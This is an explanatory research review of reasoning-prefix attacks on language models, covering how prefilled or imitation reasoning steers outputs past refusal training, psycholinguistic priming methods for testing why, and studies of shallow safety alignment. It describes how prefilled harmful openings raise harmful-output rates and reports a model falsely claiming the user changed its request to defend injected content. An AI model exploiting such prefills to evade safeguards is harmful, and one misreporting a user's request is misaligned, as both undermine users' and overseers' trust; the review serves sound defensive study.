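# Do Reasoning-Prefix Attacks Work Through Wording or Through Meaning?

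## What a reasoning-prefix attack is, and what the rival explanations predict

A reasoning-prefix attack is a way to get an AI language model to do something it would not otherwise do. The attacker writes a passage that imitates the model's own reasoning and inserts it ahead of the model's output. The model often continues from the passage as though it had produced that reasoning itself. There are three main explanations for why this works. The wording of the passage may make certain continuations more likely, the model may adopt the ideas in the passage, or the style may lead the model to treat the passage as its own.

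The right defence depends on why these attacks work. If they work through meaning, a filter that searches for particular phrases will miss a reworded attack. If they work because the model cannot tell its own text from other people's, a filter for meaning will not fix that fault. Safety researchers also insert text into models' turns to see how the models behave, and they need to know how the inserted text affects the models.

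### How a model writes, and where refusal comes in

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the sequence so far, it computes the probability P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) of every token xₜ that could come next. The software around the model picks one according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. The formula doesn't record who wrote the earlier tokens, so a word the model just produced enters the next round in the same way as a word somebody else typed.

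Developers turn this stream of tokens into a conversation with role tags, special markers that show whether text comes from the system, the user, a tool, the model's own reasoning or its answer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists the traditional roles as system, user and assistant, where the assistant is the model. The tags are themselves tokens, and they differ considerably between model families, as the tag-by-tag listing in *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) shows.

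Reasoning models have a further role for their chain of thought, in which they work through the request before giving a final answer. They write it token by token, just as they write the answer. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) traces the separate role to a conflict in training. Answers should be clean and concise, but useful reasoning is long and backtracks from dead ends, so rewarding one penalises the other. According to the paper, each tag also signals how the model should treat the text inside it. User text comes from outside, may be hostile and needs a response. Tool text is information to use but never obey. Text under the reasoning tag is the model's own thinking, which it should trust and act on.

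OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's description of how its models should behave, ranks system messages above developer messages and developer messages above user messages, and gives assistant and tool messages no authority. (The August 2026 changes listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) do not mention this order.) So reasoning in the model's own turn has no authority as a command, and if it steers the model, it does so in some other way.

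Refusal training aims to make a model decline certain requests and still answer the rest. OpenAI's rule is that the model obeys users and developers except in specific categories that call for refusal or a "safe completion", roughly a reply that helps only as far as it safely can. A model without a chain of thought has to decide whether to refuse before the first word of its reply, but a reasoning model can decide anywhere along the chain, as Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) point out in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* Some developers directly train models to use their reasoning for this decision. In deliberative alignment, the model first learns from examples to recall written safety rules and reason about them, and then a second model judges its replies for safety and rewards it accordingly.

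Yamaguchi and colleagues also measured how much refusal depends on the chain of thought. They collected 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, had four open models write five chains of thought for each, and sampled five answers from every chain. Answers from the same chain agreed on whether to refuse much more than answers that shared only the prompt. A reasoning-prefix attack therefore inserts its imitation reasoning close to the point that determines whether the model refuses.

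Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts after which the model does what the attacker wanted. Studies define success differently. StrongREJECT, a common scoring tool, scores each reply from 0 to 1 based on whether the model refused and how specific and convincing the reply is. Researchers must choose a cut-off to turn these scores into a success rate, so rates from different studies may not be comparable.

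### Tea, coffee and two places to insert a passage

For example, a model might reliably pick coffee when a user asks it to choose between tea and coffee. An attacker inserts a passage, written like the model's own reasoning, that weighs the two drinks and leans towards tea. The attack's success rate is the share of replies that then choose tea.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, built a set of 1,527 everyday choices of this kind, and for each model kept only the questions it answered the same way across seven rewordings. They chose trivial questions because a model that backs away from a harmful passage may be reacting to the harm, whether or not it registers that the passage came from elsewhere. But a preference for coffee doesn't come from refusal training, so experiments on drinks can reveal a mechanism without showing how often it would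 defeat a refusal.

Someone can put the passage about tea in the model's own turn. Text placed there is called a prefill, and the model continues it as if it had written it. Developers have long used prefills for ordinary purposes, such as forcing an answer into a fixed format. Wang and colleagues tried three kinds: reasoning cut off mid-sentence, an answer cut off mid-sentence after about 25 words, and a complete earlier reply that the model never gave.

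Some commercial models no longer allow all of this. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, its Claude models from version 4.6 on reject a prefill in the last assistant turn, though developers can still add assistant messages earlier in the conversation. Anthropic also returns its models' reasoning to developers in encrypted blocks, and its newest models check that nothing before a block has changed, according to *Preserved thinking*. Anthropic's help article on the change gives the motive as hindering distillation, the training of a rival model on Claude's outputs, rather than stopping prefix attacks. People who run an open-weight model on their own machines face none of these limits because they control the whole token stream.

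The passage can also appear in a user message or a tool output, such as a web page that the model has fetched. There it resembles the model's reasoning only in style, because a tag marks it as outside text and the model then starts a new turn with its own chain of thought. Ye and colleagues study attacks of this kind, in which the model should not mistake the imitation reasoning for its own.

There are good reasons to expect a passage to work differently in a prefill than in a user message. In a prefill, the model has to finish a half-written sentence in favour of tea, so continuity of grammar and topic alone might lead it to choose tea. A passage in a user message has to influence the model across the boundary between turns. But a user message has authority that a prefill lacks, and a model might pick tea just because the user seems to want it.

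The tag also changes how confidently a model continues the same text. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answers to 20 prompts, some written by the model itself and the rest by four other models. Each answer appeared as an assistant turn, as a user turn, and without tags. They measured entropy, H = −Σ p log p over the possible next tokens, which is low when one token has nearly all the probability. Entropy was lower for the model's own text and under the assistant tag, and lowest when the two were combined. Before its training as an assistant, the same model had nearly the same entropy on its own text as on other models' text, and the tags made only a modest difference.

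An attacker's prefill is usually off-policy text, meaning text from another source, but it sits where the text is normally on-policy, meaning the model produced it in that context. The prefill therefore benefits from the reasoning tag but not from being familiar to the model. Imitation reasoning in a user message has neither advantage, unless the imitation is good enough to make up for the missing tag.

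Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, compared the placements directly, though only in a case study of one question. They asked DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, for the five most important American presidents, and put the same first-person instruction to leave out Lincoln in the user message, the system prompt or the chain of thought. The model left him out every time. When the instruction was in the user message, the model attributed the omission to the user's wishes in its reasoning. When it was in the system prompt, the model referred to notes in "the assistant's think section", and when it was in the chain of thought, the model wrote "my own decision".

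That last phrase was in the inserted text, so the model may have simply copied it. But the model did not repeat the phrase when it appeared in the user message. A model's stated reasons are weak evidence of what caused its behavior. Still, the three placements seem to have produced the same outcome in different ways, which a success rate alone would not show.

### Three explanations

Under all three explanations, the inserted passage shifts the model's probabilities for the next token, but the explanations differ in which features of the passage cause the shift.

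The priming account holds that a passage influences the model through its surface form (its words, syntax, formatting and tokenization) rather than through what it says. In lexical priming, earlier words make the same or associated words more likely later, whatever the text as a whole asserts. Structural priming is the same effect for sentence structure. A passage in favour of tea mentions tea often, surrounds it with pleasant words, and may break off at a phrase that usually introduces a verdict. "Tea" is then a likely next word, much as "pepper" is likely after "salt and". Taken strictly, this account implies that a passage arguing against tea with the same vocabulary would push the model towards tea almost as strongly.

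Semantic commitment means that the model acts on the meaning of the inserted text, and would still do so if the text were reworded. When the passage states that tea is the better choice, the model takes this as a premise and builds its later reasoning on it. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) gives an example of what commitment might look like. The request was for a haiku about a quark, but the experimenters planted the concept of an antibiotic in a small reasoning model, and also warned it about the true topic. The model justified the planted topic by falsely claiming in its chain of thought that the user had corrected the request to antibiotics, then wrote a haiku about antibiotics. Commitment in this sense does not require good arguments, since a model may adopt a conclusion without weighing the case for it.

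Role attribution is the model's internal classification of whose text it is reading. If the model classifies the passage about tea as its own reasoning, it treats the choice of tea as already made, because later text is supposed to act on the conclusions reached in the reasoning. Ye and colleagues hold that style affects this classification more than tags do, and they test this with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. On this view, weak or even absurd reasons for tea could work almost as well as good ones, provided they are written in the style of the model's own reasoning.

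### Four changes that could tell them apart

The explanations can all be partly right, since one passage can repeat a word, make a claim and sound like the model. But they predict different results when a researcher changes one feature of the passage and keeps the rest the same. In the table, "pull" means the rise in the share of replies that choose tea.

| Change to the tea passage | Surface-form priming | Semantic commitment | Role attribution |
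|---|---|---|---|
| Reword it and keep the meaning | Pull weakens as the original words and structures go | Pull stays | Pull stays if the new wording still sounds like the model's reasoning, and drops if it does not |
| Keep the style and conclude for cocoa | Much of the pull towards tea stays, because most of the words do | Answer moves to cocoa | Answer moves to cocoa, however poor the reasons |
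| Move it from the model's turn to another role | Pull mostly stays, with some loss over distance | Pull stays if the model accepts the claim from that source | Pull drops if tags settle the role, and stays if style does |
| Interrupt the model after the passage | Pull fades as new text comes between | Pull stays, and the model can argue for tea in new words | Pull stays unless the model now classes the passage as foreign |

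Paraphrasing the prefix is an obvious test, but the result is easy to misread because most paraphrases change the style as well as the words. A weaker effect would then fit both priming and role attribution. A researcher can separate the two explanations by testing one paraphrase in the model's style and another in neutral prose. Priming predicts that both will weaken the effect, while role attribution predicts a large drop only for the neutral one.

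The new conclusion has to be a third drink, such as cocoa. The model would have said coffee anyway, so a reply of "coffee" could mean that it followed the passage or that it ignored it. Changing the conclusion separates priming from the other two accounts but does little to separate those two from each other. Making the reasons for cocoa sillier might help with that. If a model follows silly reasons as readily as sensible ones, that rules out persuasion, but the model could still be adopting the conclusion without weighing the reasons for it.

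*The Self-Correction Illusion* provides a good model for testing the change of role. In its illustrated example, the same false sum, 5 × 16 = 96, appears byte for byte in five conditions, and only the role tag around it differs. This method alone isn't enough for the tea passage, because moving a passage doesn't change its style. If style outweighs tags, role attribution predicts the same result as priming, so the researcher has to reword the passage as well as move it. It is also better to move the passage to a tool output than to a user message, because the model could interpret a user's apparent liking for tea as a request.

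An interruption can be neutral or pointed. After their invented earlier replies, Wang and colleagues used a neutral one, in which the user acknowledges the reply and asks for one final answer. In a separate follow-up, they asked the model whether any of its earlier text came from somewhere else. They scored resistance (the model moves away from the passage's position) separately from detection (it says the text is not its own), since a model may do either without the other. Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes Claude models that typically disown an unlikely prefilled reply as an accident. A pointed question like "did you mean that?" may itself prompt the model to reconsider whose text it is, so a return to coffee after such a question is weaker evidence about the original pull than a return after a neutral interruption.

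Wang and colleagues add a control that works with all four changes. They insert passages that argue for the model's usual choice as well as passages that argue against it. If a model grows suspicious of inserted reasoning even when that reasoning favours coffee, the model's usual choice, the suspicion cannot come only from disagreement with the conclusion.

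## How priming experiments separate form from meaning

Psychologists who study language have worked on a similar problem since the 1970s. Reading one word or sentence changes how people respond to the next, and the cause could be the first text's meaning, grammar or letters. Psychologists separate these causes mainly with priming experiments, in which an experimenter presents one piece of text, called the prime, and measures the response to a second, called the target. The experimenter changes one property of the prime, keeps the rest the same, and checks whether the response changes.

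### Related words, expected words and repeated words

Meyer and Schvaneveldt (1971), in *Facilitation in Recognizing Pairs of Words*, used a lexical decision task, in which people judge whether strings of letters are real words. Twelve high school students saw two strings at once and pressed "yes" if both were words. Some pairs were common associates, such as "bread" and "butter". The experimenters shuffled the second words to make unrelated pairs, such as "bread" and "doctor". On average, students took 855 milliseconds to answer for related pairs and 940 for unrelated ones. In a second experiment, another group judged whether the two strings were of the same kind (both words or both nonwords), and answered 117 milliseconds faster for related pairs than for unrelated ones.

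Shuffling kept the words the same in both conditions, so length, spelling and familiarity can't explain the gap. The correct answer was also the same in both. But the result doesn't prove that the students took in what the words meant. Meyer and Schvaneveldt pointed out that memory might store associated words close together. A reader could then get from one to the next faster, even when checking only whether each string is a word.

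Psychologists call this effect semantic priming, but among the explanations for reasoning-prefix attacks it counts as lexical priming, because "bread" next to "butter" is not a claim that a reader could accept or reject.

People also guess what is coming next. In 1977 the psychologist James Neely separated this guessing from association. Participants learned that after the word "body" they should expect part of a building, such as "door", although "body" is more closely associated with "heart". Compared with a neutral prime, when the target followed "body" by a quarter of a second, people responded faster to "heart" but no faster to "door". When the delay was most of a second or more, they responded faster to "door" and slower to "heart". Neither association nor expectation alone can produce both patterns. Association acts quickly and without intention, while expectation takes longer and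 can override it.

The University at Albany's *James H. Neely* page describes a third mechanism in Neely's later theory, in which people check whether the target is related to the prime after seeing the target. They do this when deciding whether a string of letters is a word, but not when reading it aloud, so the choice of task can create part of a priming effect.

Repeated words raise another problem, because someone who recognises "table" faster the second time may find the word easier to process or may just remember seeing it. *The Pros and Cons of Masked Priming* notes that ordinary repetition experiments don't show which is happening. Forster and Davis addressed this in *Repetition priming and frequency attenuation in lexical access* (1984) by hiding the prime. In masked priming, a row of hash marks appears, followed by the prime for about 50 or 60 milliseconds and then immediately by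 the target. Most people don't notice the prime, so they can't remember it or use it to guess.

Forster and Davis compared common words with rare ones in six experiments with 164 students. Repeating a visible word helps more when the word is rare. With masked primes, repetition helped common and rare words about equally, which suggests that the extra benefit for rare words came from memory of the first exposure. Later experiments found a small extra benefit even with masking. According to Sereno (1991), Forster and Davis also found no priming from words that only looked like the target, and none when they repeated a nonword. They concluded that repeated letters were not enough to cause priming and that the reader had to access the same word twice. That conclusion is less secure now, because later experiments found priming between some look-alike words.

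### Repeated grammar

English often has two structures for the same content, such as the prepositional-object dative "The boss gave a bone to the dog" and the double-object dative "The boss gave the dog a bone." Kathryn Bock's *Syntactic persistence in language production* (1986) tested whether speakers reuse a structure they have just heard. Participants, who believed the experiment was about memory, repeated a sentence aloud and then described a picture of an unrelated event. Bock varied the structure of the sentence and kept the picture the same. Speakers tended to describe the picture in the structure they had just repeated. The topic of the sentence can't explain this, because both versions meant nearly the same thing.

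A speaker who has just said "to" might still be repeating that word rather than the structure. In follow-up work in 1989, Bock found that sentences with "for" primed sentences with "to" about as well as other sentences with "to" did. So in people, structural priming does not depend on repeating function words, the small grammatical words such as "to", "the" and "by".

Martin Pickering and Holly Branigan (1998) tested whether repeating a verb makes people more likely to reuse a sentence structure. Participants completed pairs of written sentence fragments. The first fragment allowed only one structure, and the second stopped just after the verb, which left the choice open. Some pairs shared a verb and others didn't. People reused the structure even when the verbs differed, so repeated words can't be the whole cause. They reused it more when the verb was the same, an effect psychologists call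 the lexical boost, so grammar isn't fully independent of particular words either.

Replacing the words of an inserted passage with synonyms may not remove the whole effect of its form, because the sentence structures stay the same and can have an effect of their own.

### A priming measure for language models

Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues (2021), in *Structural Persistence in Language Models*, adapted the method to language models. A model has no reaction time, but researchers can calculate the probability it gives to any sentence. They defined the priming effect as:

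priming effect = log P(target | matching prime) − log P(target | non-matching prime)

For example, the target might be "The professor sent the tea to the band". The matching prime is "A pilot bought a pie for an attorney", and the non-matching prime is "A pilot bought an attorney a pie". The log probability of the target is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. If the target is twice as likely after the matching prime as after the non-matching one, the effect is log 2, or about 0.69. An effect of zero means the prime's structure made no difference, and a negative effect means the target was more likely after the non-matching prime.

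Both terms use the same target sentence, so it doesn't matter how likely that sentence was to begin with. An earlier measure compared two different targets after one prime, and researchers who used it had to correct statistically for how common each target was. Similarly, researchers learn more by comparing the probability of "tea" after two versions of a passage than by comparing "tea" with "coffee" after one, because the second comparison includes the model's existing preference.

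Sinclair and colleagues also compared the effects for the two structures in each pair. They counted a positive effect for both as evidence of structural priming and, to some extent, a positive effect for one and almost none for the other. They did not count a positive effect for one and a negative effect for the other, because a model can produce that pattern when one kind of prime raises the probability of target sentences in general, whatever their structure. In DialoGPT-small, for example, a passive prime made passive sentences much more likely, but it also raised the probability of active sentences more than an active prime did.

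The researchers built about 1.3 million pairs of sentences. In the core set, prime and target shared no nouns or verbs, used different articles, and contained no nouns or verbs that people commonly associate with each other. The researchers tested versions of GPT-2, DialoGPT and GPT-Neo, all very small by current standards. Most of the models showed some structural priming for most structures, but only the two largest GPT-2 models showed it in both directions for both pairs of structures.

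In GPT2-large, the target was more probable after the matching prime in 81.0% of passive cases, 72.1% of double-object, 65.4% of prepositional-object and 60.5% of active, where 50% would mean no effect. The passive figure may be slightly inflated because every passive prime and target shared the word "by". The dative pairs shared no words, so word repetition can't explain their results.

### How much of the effect depends on particular words

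When Sinclair and colleagues let prime and target share words, the priming effect in GPT2-large rose sharply. As in people, repeating the verb increased priming more than repeating the nouns. But for active and double-object sentences, the largest increase came from repeating only the function words, which people do not need for priming. This is likely because some attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, copy tokens that appeared earlier. Repeating the whole sentence had a larger effect than any partial overlap, with scores from 2.5 for active sentences to 10.1 for double objects.

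Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair (2024), in *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?*, looked for where in the target sentence the effect occurs. They calculated the same difference in log probability for each token, so that the token scores add up to the sentence score. They tested GPT2-large and seven-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2, Falcon and Mistral, including some trained as assistants.

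The breakdown showed a flaw in the sentence score. In the core set, sentence pairs that showed strong priming for one dative structure usually showed weak or negative priming for the other, and only 26 to 38% of cases were positive in both directions. But the two versions of a target begin with the same words, such as "The girl gave the". Neither version has a structure for the prime to match yet, so the score for those words reflects only a general preference for one prime over the other. When the researchers counted only the tokens after the two versions diverge, the negative correlation between the two priming effects weakened from −0.76 to −0.52 for Llama-2-chat. A researcher who scores a model's whole reply to an inserted passage could make the same mistake, because the opening words may be identical whether or not the model follows the passage.

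The token scores also distinguish repetition from a more abstract effect. When prime and target shared nouns, the scores rose only at those nouns. When they shared a verb, the scores also rose several tokens later, at nouns that the prime did not contain. After a double-object prime with "gave", for instance, the model assigned more probability to nouns for people in the position where that structure puts the recipient.

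Jumelet and colleagues then ran a regression to find which sentence properties predicted the size of the priming effect. Shared words, especially verbs, prepositions and articles, were the strongest predictor. Similarity in meaning between individual words was a weaker predictor, and the overall similarity of the two sentences' meanings did not predict priming. Together, the factors accounted for only about a quarter of the variation.

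The experiments also showed an inverse frequency effect, in which rarer or more surprising primes have a stronger influence. Psychologists have found the same effect in people. Primes had larger effects when the model assigned them a low probability, and when they used a verb in the structure where it occurs less often. Simple copying would not produce this pattern. The experiments didn't test whether the effect extends beyond grammar, but if it does, it could help distinguish priming from role attribution. An inserted passage with unusual wording might then prime the model more strongly, whereas under role attribution, wording unlike the model's own should weaken the attack.

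The experiments do not support a clean division between form and meaning inside the model. Sinclair and colleagues tried primes that were grammatical but absurd, such as a newspaper grabbing a pot. People show similar structural priming from nonsense and from ordinary sentences. With the absurd primes, GPT2-large's priming effect shrank for passive and double-object targets and turned negative for active and prepositional-object targets. So a researcher who makes an inserted passage absurd to test whether the model still follows it may also weaken the influence of the passage's grammar.

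### Priming in text that the model writes

The probability measure applies to a fixed target sentence, but in a reasoning-prefix attack the model writes its own continuation, choosing from a huge number of possible sentences. A small increase in the probability of one sentence might never change what the model writes.

Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026), in *Patterns of Priming in Production*, tested this in seven base models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. Base models have not had the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The models completed openings such as "The student sent the", and a classifier labelled each completion as a prepositional object, a double object or neither. The researchers varied the prime, which is the text before the opening: nothing, a sentence that was not a dative, a dative with the other structure, or a dative with the matching structure. In this test,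 the prime and the opening were on unrelated topics. The table gives the average of the seven models' rates.

| Text before the opening | Prepositional-object completions | Double-object completions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| A sentence that is not a dative | 8.7% | 2.6% |
| A dative with the other structure | 19.9% | 4.3% |
| A dative with the matching structure | 27.3% | 9.0% |

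The third row is the most useful comparison because it shows the effect of a dative with the wrong structure. Prepositional objects increase by about 18 points between the first and last rows. A dative with the wrong structure produces about 11 of those points, perhaps because any sentence about giving makes another one more likely, and the matching structure adds only about 7. A researcher with only the first and last rows would attribute all 18 to structural priming. For double objects, the total increase is much smaller, and the matching structure accounts for most of it. Compared with the third row, the matching structure more than doubles the rate of double objects but raises the rate of prepositional objects by only about a third.

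In another test, the opening reused a person from the prime, so the two sentences read like a story. The average rate after a matching prime then rose from 27.3% to 33.3% for prepositional objects and from 9.0% to 21.2% for double objects. The increase for prepositional objects was not statistically reliable in one model, Gemma-2-9B. Pucci and colleagues acknowledge that either the coherence of the story or the repeated noun could have caused the increases. Completions that reused the structure also reused more of the prime's words, so priming of words and grammar tends to occur together in generated text.

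The absolute rates depend heavily on the classifier. On hand-labelled completions from three of the models, between 28% and 50% of the completions it labelled as prepositional objects were something else, and it missed more than a third of the double objects. When the researchers used a hand-labelled sample of 2,700 completions, most differences were in the same direction, but few were statistically reliable. For unrelated primes, the only reliable increase was for prepositional objects in one model, Phi-2, compared with no prime. Weaker results are expected from a much smaller sample, but the evidence for priming in generated text still comes mainly from the automatic labels.

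### Crossing form with meaning

Each of these experiments changes either form or meaning while holding the other roughly constant. A crossed design changes both, in every combination, so one experiment can measure the effect of each and test whether the two effects depend on each other.

Suppose a researcher inserts a passage arguing for tea and counts a reply as compliant if the model chooses tea. The researcher also writes three variants. The first makes the same argument in new words and sentence structures. The second keeps the words and structures as far as possible but no longer favours tea. The third changes both the wording and the meaning. The compliance rates below are invented for illustration.

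| | Same meaning | New meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same form** | 60% | 45% |
| **New form** | 12% | 5% |

The effect of form is the average of the top row minus the average of the bottom row: (60 + 45)/2 − (12 + 5)/2 = 52.5 − 8.5 = 44 points. The effect of meaning is the average of the left column minus the average of the right column: (60 + 12)/2 − (45 + 5)/2 = 36 − 25 = 11 points.

The interaction is how much one effect depends on the other. Keeping the form adds 48 points (60 − 12) when the meaning is the same and 40 points (45 − 5) when it is new, so the interaction is 8 points. The original wording seems to matter slightly more when the passage also makes the original claim.

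That last statement depends on the scale, however. The priming measure for language models uses log probabilities, so it compares ratios rather than differences. On that scale, keeping the form multiplies compliance by 5 when the meaning is the same (60/12) and by 9 when it is new (45/5), so the interaction reverses. Both scales are valid, but a researcher has to choose one before seeing the results.

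The interaction is also the hardest of the three effects to measure. With 100 independent attempts for each variant, the standard error is about 4 points for the form effect and the meaning effect, and about 8 for the interaction. The form effect would be unmistakable and the meaning effect fairly clear, but an interaction of 8 points could easily be due to chance. With 400 attempts for each variant, the interaction's standard error would fall to about 4 points.

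Results like these would fit the priming account much better than semantic commitment, because the model often chooses tea after a passage that no longer favours it and rarely does so after one that favours it in new words. But role attribution could explain the same 44 points if the new wording also changed the style.

The researcher also can't conclude that form is four times as important as meaning. The variants might have changed the wording completely and the meaning only a little, and the two kinds of change have no common unit. Reporting how much the variants differ, for example by having people rate them, would help. The design also needs a condition with no passage. If the model chose tea 5% of the time without a passage, the passage with new form and new meaning had no effect, but if it never chose tea without one, even that passage had some influence. The results from Pucci and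 colleagues show that the choice of comparison can account for more than half of an apparent effect.

### What does not carry over from people

Neely used reaction times to track how association and expectation developed over time. A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, whether the token is obvious or surprising, so its speed is a poor measure of how easily it reached an answer. Probabilities and compliance rates show how much a passage influenced the model, but not whether the influence was quick and automatic. Researchers can put more text between the passage and the answer, or let the model reason for longer, but either change gives the model new text to respond to as well as more computation.

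Masking has no good equivalent in language models either. Forster and Davis could show people a word so briefly that they had no memory of it, so any remaining effect had to come from something other than that memory. A model can attend to every earlier token in its context window, the stretch of text that it can process at once. An experimenter who controls only the text can't make a passage influence the model while also keeping the model from attending to it.

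Sinclair and colleagues put short, unrelated sentences between prime and target and found that priming in GPT2-large weakened with distance. It fell drastically for datives but stayed fairly strong for active and passive sentences. People show a similar decline, which psychologists often attribute to fading activation in memory. The prime remains available to the model word for word, so the decline in priming must come from how much weight the model gives it. Even if an inserted passage stops affecting a model's output after an interruption, the passage is still available to the model, and later text that refers back to it could restore its influence.

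Priming also grew as Sinclair and colleagues increased the number of matching primes from one to five. They always compared these with a single non-matching prime, so part of the growth may come from the longer run of similar sentences rather than from the shared structure. Psychologists disagree about whether such accumulation in people comes from lingering activation or from learning that permanently adjusts their expectations. The model's weights, which are the numbers set during training, stayed fixed in these experiments, so any adjustment came from the text in the model's input and lasted only while that text was there.

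Models are easier to study than people in one respect, because a researcher can give a model the same question after every version of a passage, starting each time from an empty context. Meyer and Schvaneveldt had to compare responses to different pairs of strings. They never showed a student the same string twice, because the first exposure would have affected the second.

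## The view that the wording does the work

The case for wording begins with a discovery about where safety training changes a model. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared two chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-IT, with the base models behind them. They gave both members of each pair 330 harmful requests with harmful answers already written, and measured how much the two models disagreed about each next token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

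D = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

Here p(v) is the probability that the chat model gives token v, q(v) is the probability that the base model gives it, and the sum runs over every possible token. D is zero when the models agree exactly. It was high for the first few tokens of the harmful answers and much lower after that, which means that once an answer was under way, the chat model predicted its next words much as the base model did.

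The chat models opened more than 96% of their replies to these requests with a stock refusal phrase. When the researchers started the base models' answers with phrases like these, harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama-2, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma, although neither base model had any safety training. Harmful openings had the opposite effect on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which produced harmful content in 42.1% of cases when the researchers prefilled the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57.0% when they prefilled 40.

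Qi and colleagues explain this by how safety training works. People who write training examples rarely write an answer that starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never produces the harmful openings that would earn a penalty. Training can therefore take a shortcut:

P(harmful answer) = P(first token) × P(rest | first token)

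If the first factor is close to zero, the product is too, even when the second factor is close to one. An attacker who supplies the first token removes the first factor, which is the only one that training changed.

This fits the priming account well. The base models had learned from ordinary text how refusals usually continue, and a few opening words were enough to make them produce one. The experiment shows where safety training acts, but it doesn't show which property of the opening words matters, because "I cannot" is both a common start to a refusal and a statement that the model will not help.

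How strongly the opening words influence the rest of the answer also depends on training. The researchers further fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples of answers that start harmfully and then switch to a refusal, along with ordinary requests to preserve its usefulness. Prefills then succeeded only 2.8% to 4.5% of the time. The examples were barely coherent as English, so the model had learned to abandon a continuation that both grammar and topic favoured.

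Later work has mostly confirmed the finding for standard training. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that early tokens receive a stronger training signal because they influence every later prediction. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves a related theorem, that the model's tendency to stay consistent with its earlier text keeps safety updates small at later positions. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes current alignment as shallow.

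Other training methods have more effect on later tokens. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), training on examples in a staged order suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens nearly three times as much as standard preference training did.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) helps the wording view because it suggests that a model can continue a text even when its activations carry information that the text is harmful. The further a harmful answer went, the more clearly the activations marked it as harmful. But this signal was clear mainly when the researchers reinserted the tokens that open the assistant's turn, and it was much weaker at the words of the answer itself.

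### Similar openings, opposite answers

Llama-2 and Gemma had no chain of thought, so their first tokens were also the start of the answer. For reasoning models, the closest evidence comes from the comparison that Yamaguchi and colleagues made between answers from the same chain of thought and answers that shared only the prompt. They added 500 borderline prompts to their 1,946 for it, and calculated two averages:

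spread given the prompt = (1/n) Σᵢ σ[sᵢ]

spread given the prompt and the chain = (1/n) Σᵢ (1/kᵢ) Σⱼ σ[sᵢⱼ]

The scores run from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance, and σ is their standard deviation. The set sᵢ holds all the scores for prompt i, and sᵢⱼ holds the scores from that prompt's chain j. There are n prompts, and prompt i has kᵢ chains. If one chain always led to refusal and another always led to compliance, the first spread would be 0.5 and the second would be 0.

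| Model | Mean compliance score | Spread given the prompt | Spread given the prompt and the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Part of the drop in spread would appear even if the chains had no effect, because the five answers from one chain tend to vary less than all 25 for a prompt, especially when one outcome is rare. But every model had some prompts whose spread fell from about 0.5 to about 0, and sample size can't explain those drops. Still, a finished chain usually contains the model's verdict, so we should expect the answer to match it.

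The researchers cut chains after each sentence and had the model write the rest ten times, to find out where in the chain the outcome was settled. They used 32 prompts per model, chosen because different chains led to opposite outcomes. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the spread of outcomes fell sharply near the start, in many cases after a single sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, it fell gradually over the whole chain.

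They then took opening sentences from the Llama model's own chains, inserted them as prefills, and sampled 15 completions for each. Two openings for one prompt named the same request in nearly the same words, but the mean compliance score was 0.98 after one and 0.00 after the other. The same two sentences gave 1.00 and 0.13 in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which, like the Llama model, learned to reason by imitating the larger DeepSeek-R1.

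This is probably the best evidence for the wording view in reasoning models. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both models inherited associations between certain openings and certain outcomes from their teacher. DeepSeek documents safety training for the teacher but none for the distilled models, so their refusals may be largely imitation. However, the researchers did not test the teacher or try the Qwen model's openings on the Llama model.

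The two sentences also differ in meaning. The one that led to refusal reports that somebody is asking the model for help, which gives the model a request to refuse. The one that led to compliance presents the topic as something the model is working out for itself, with nobody asking.

The other 28 published openings, which cover six prompts, follow the same pattern. Nine of them say outright that someone is asking. In the Llama model, eight of those nine scored 0.00 and the other scored 0.07. In the Qwen model, none of the nine scored above 0.15. The remaining 19 ranged from 0.00 to 0.99 in the Llama model. Openings that left out the asker and differed only in small words often scored close together, such as 0.98 and 0.87 for the same request. If exact wording had a strong effect, those scores should have been further apart. But whether an opening mentions the asker doesn't fully explain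 its score, because a third opening for that request also left out the asker and scored only 0.18.

The contrast with GPT-OSS-20B further limits the wording view. OpenAI trained that model with reinforcement learning and deliberative alignment, while the distilled models learned by copying finished chains of reasoning. A model trained by copying may learn how deliberation usually begins and ends without learning the steps between. But GPT-OSS-20B is also more than twice as large as the Llama model, so the comparison can't separate the effect of training from the effect of size.

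Yamaguchi and colleagues also looked for refusal in the models' activations. They took the average activation for refused cases minus the average for complied cases, scaled the difference to length one to get a direction r, and removed that direction from every activation x:

x′ = x − r(r · x)

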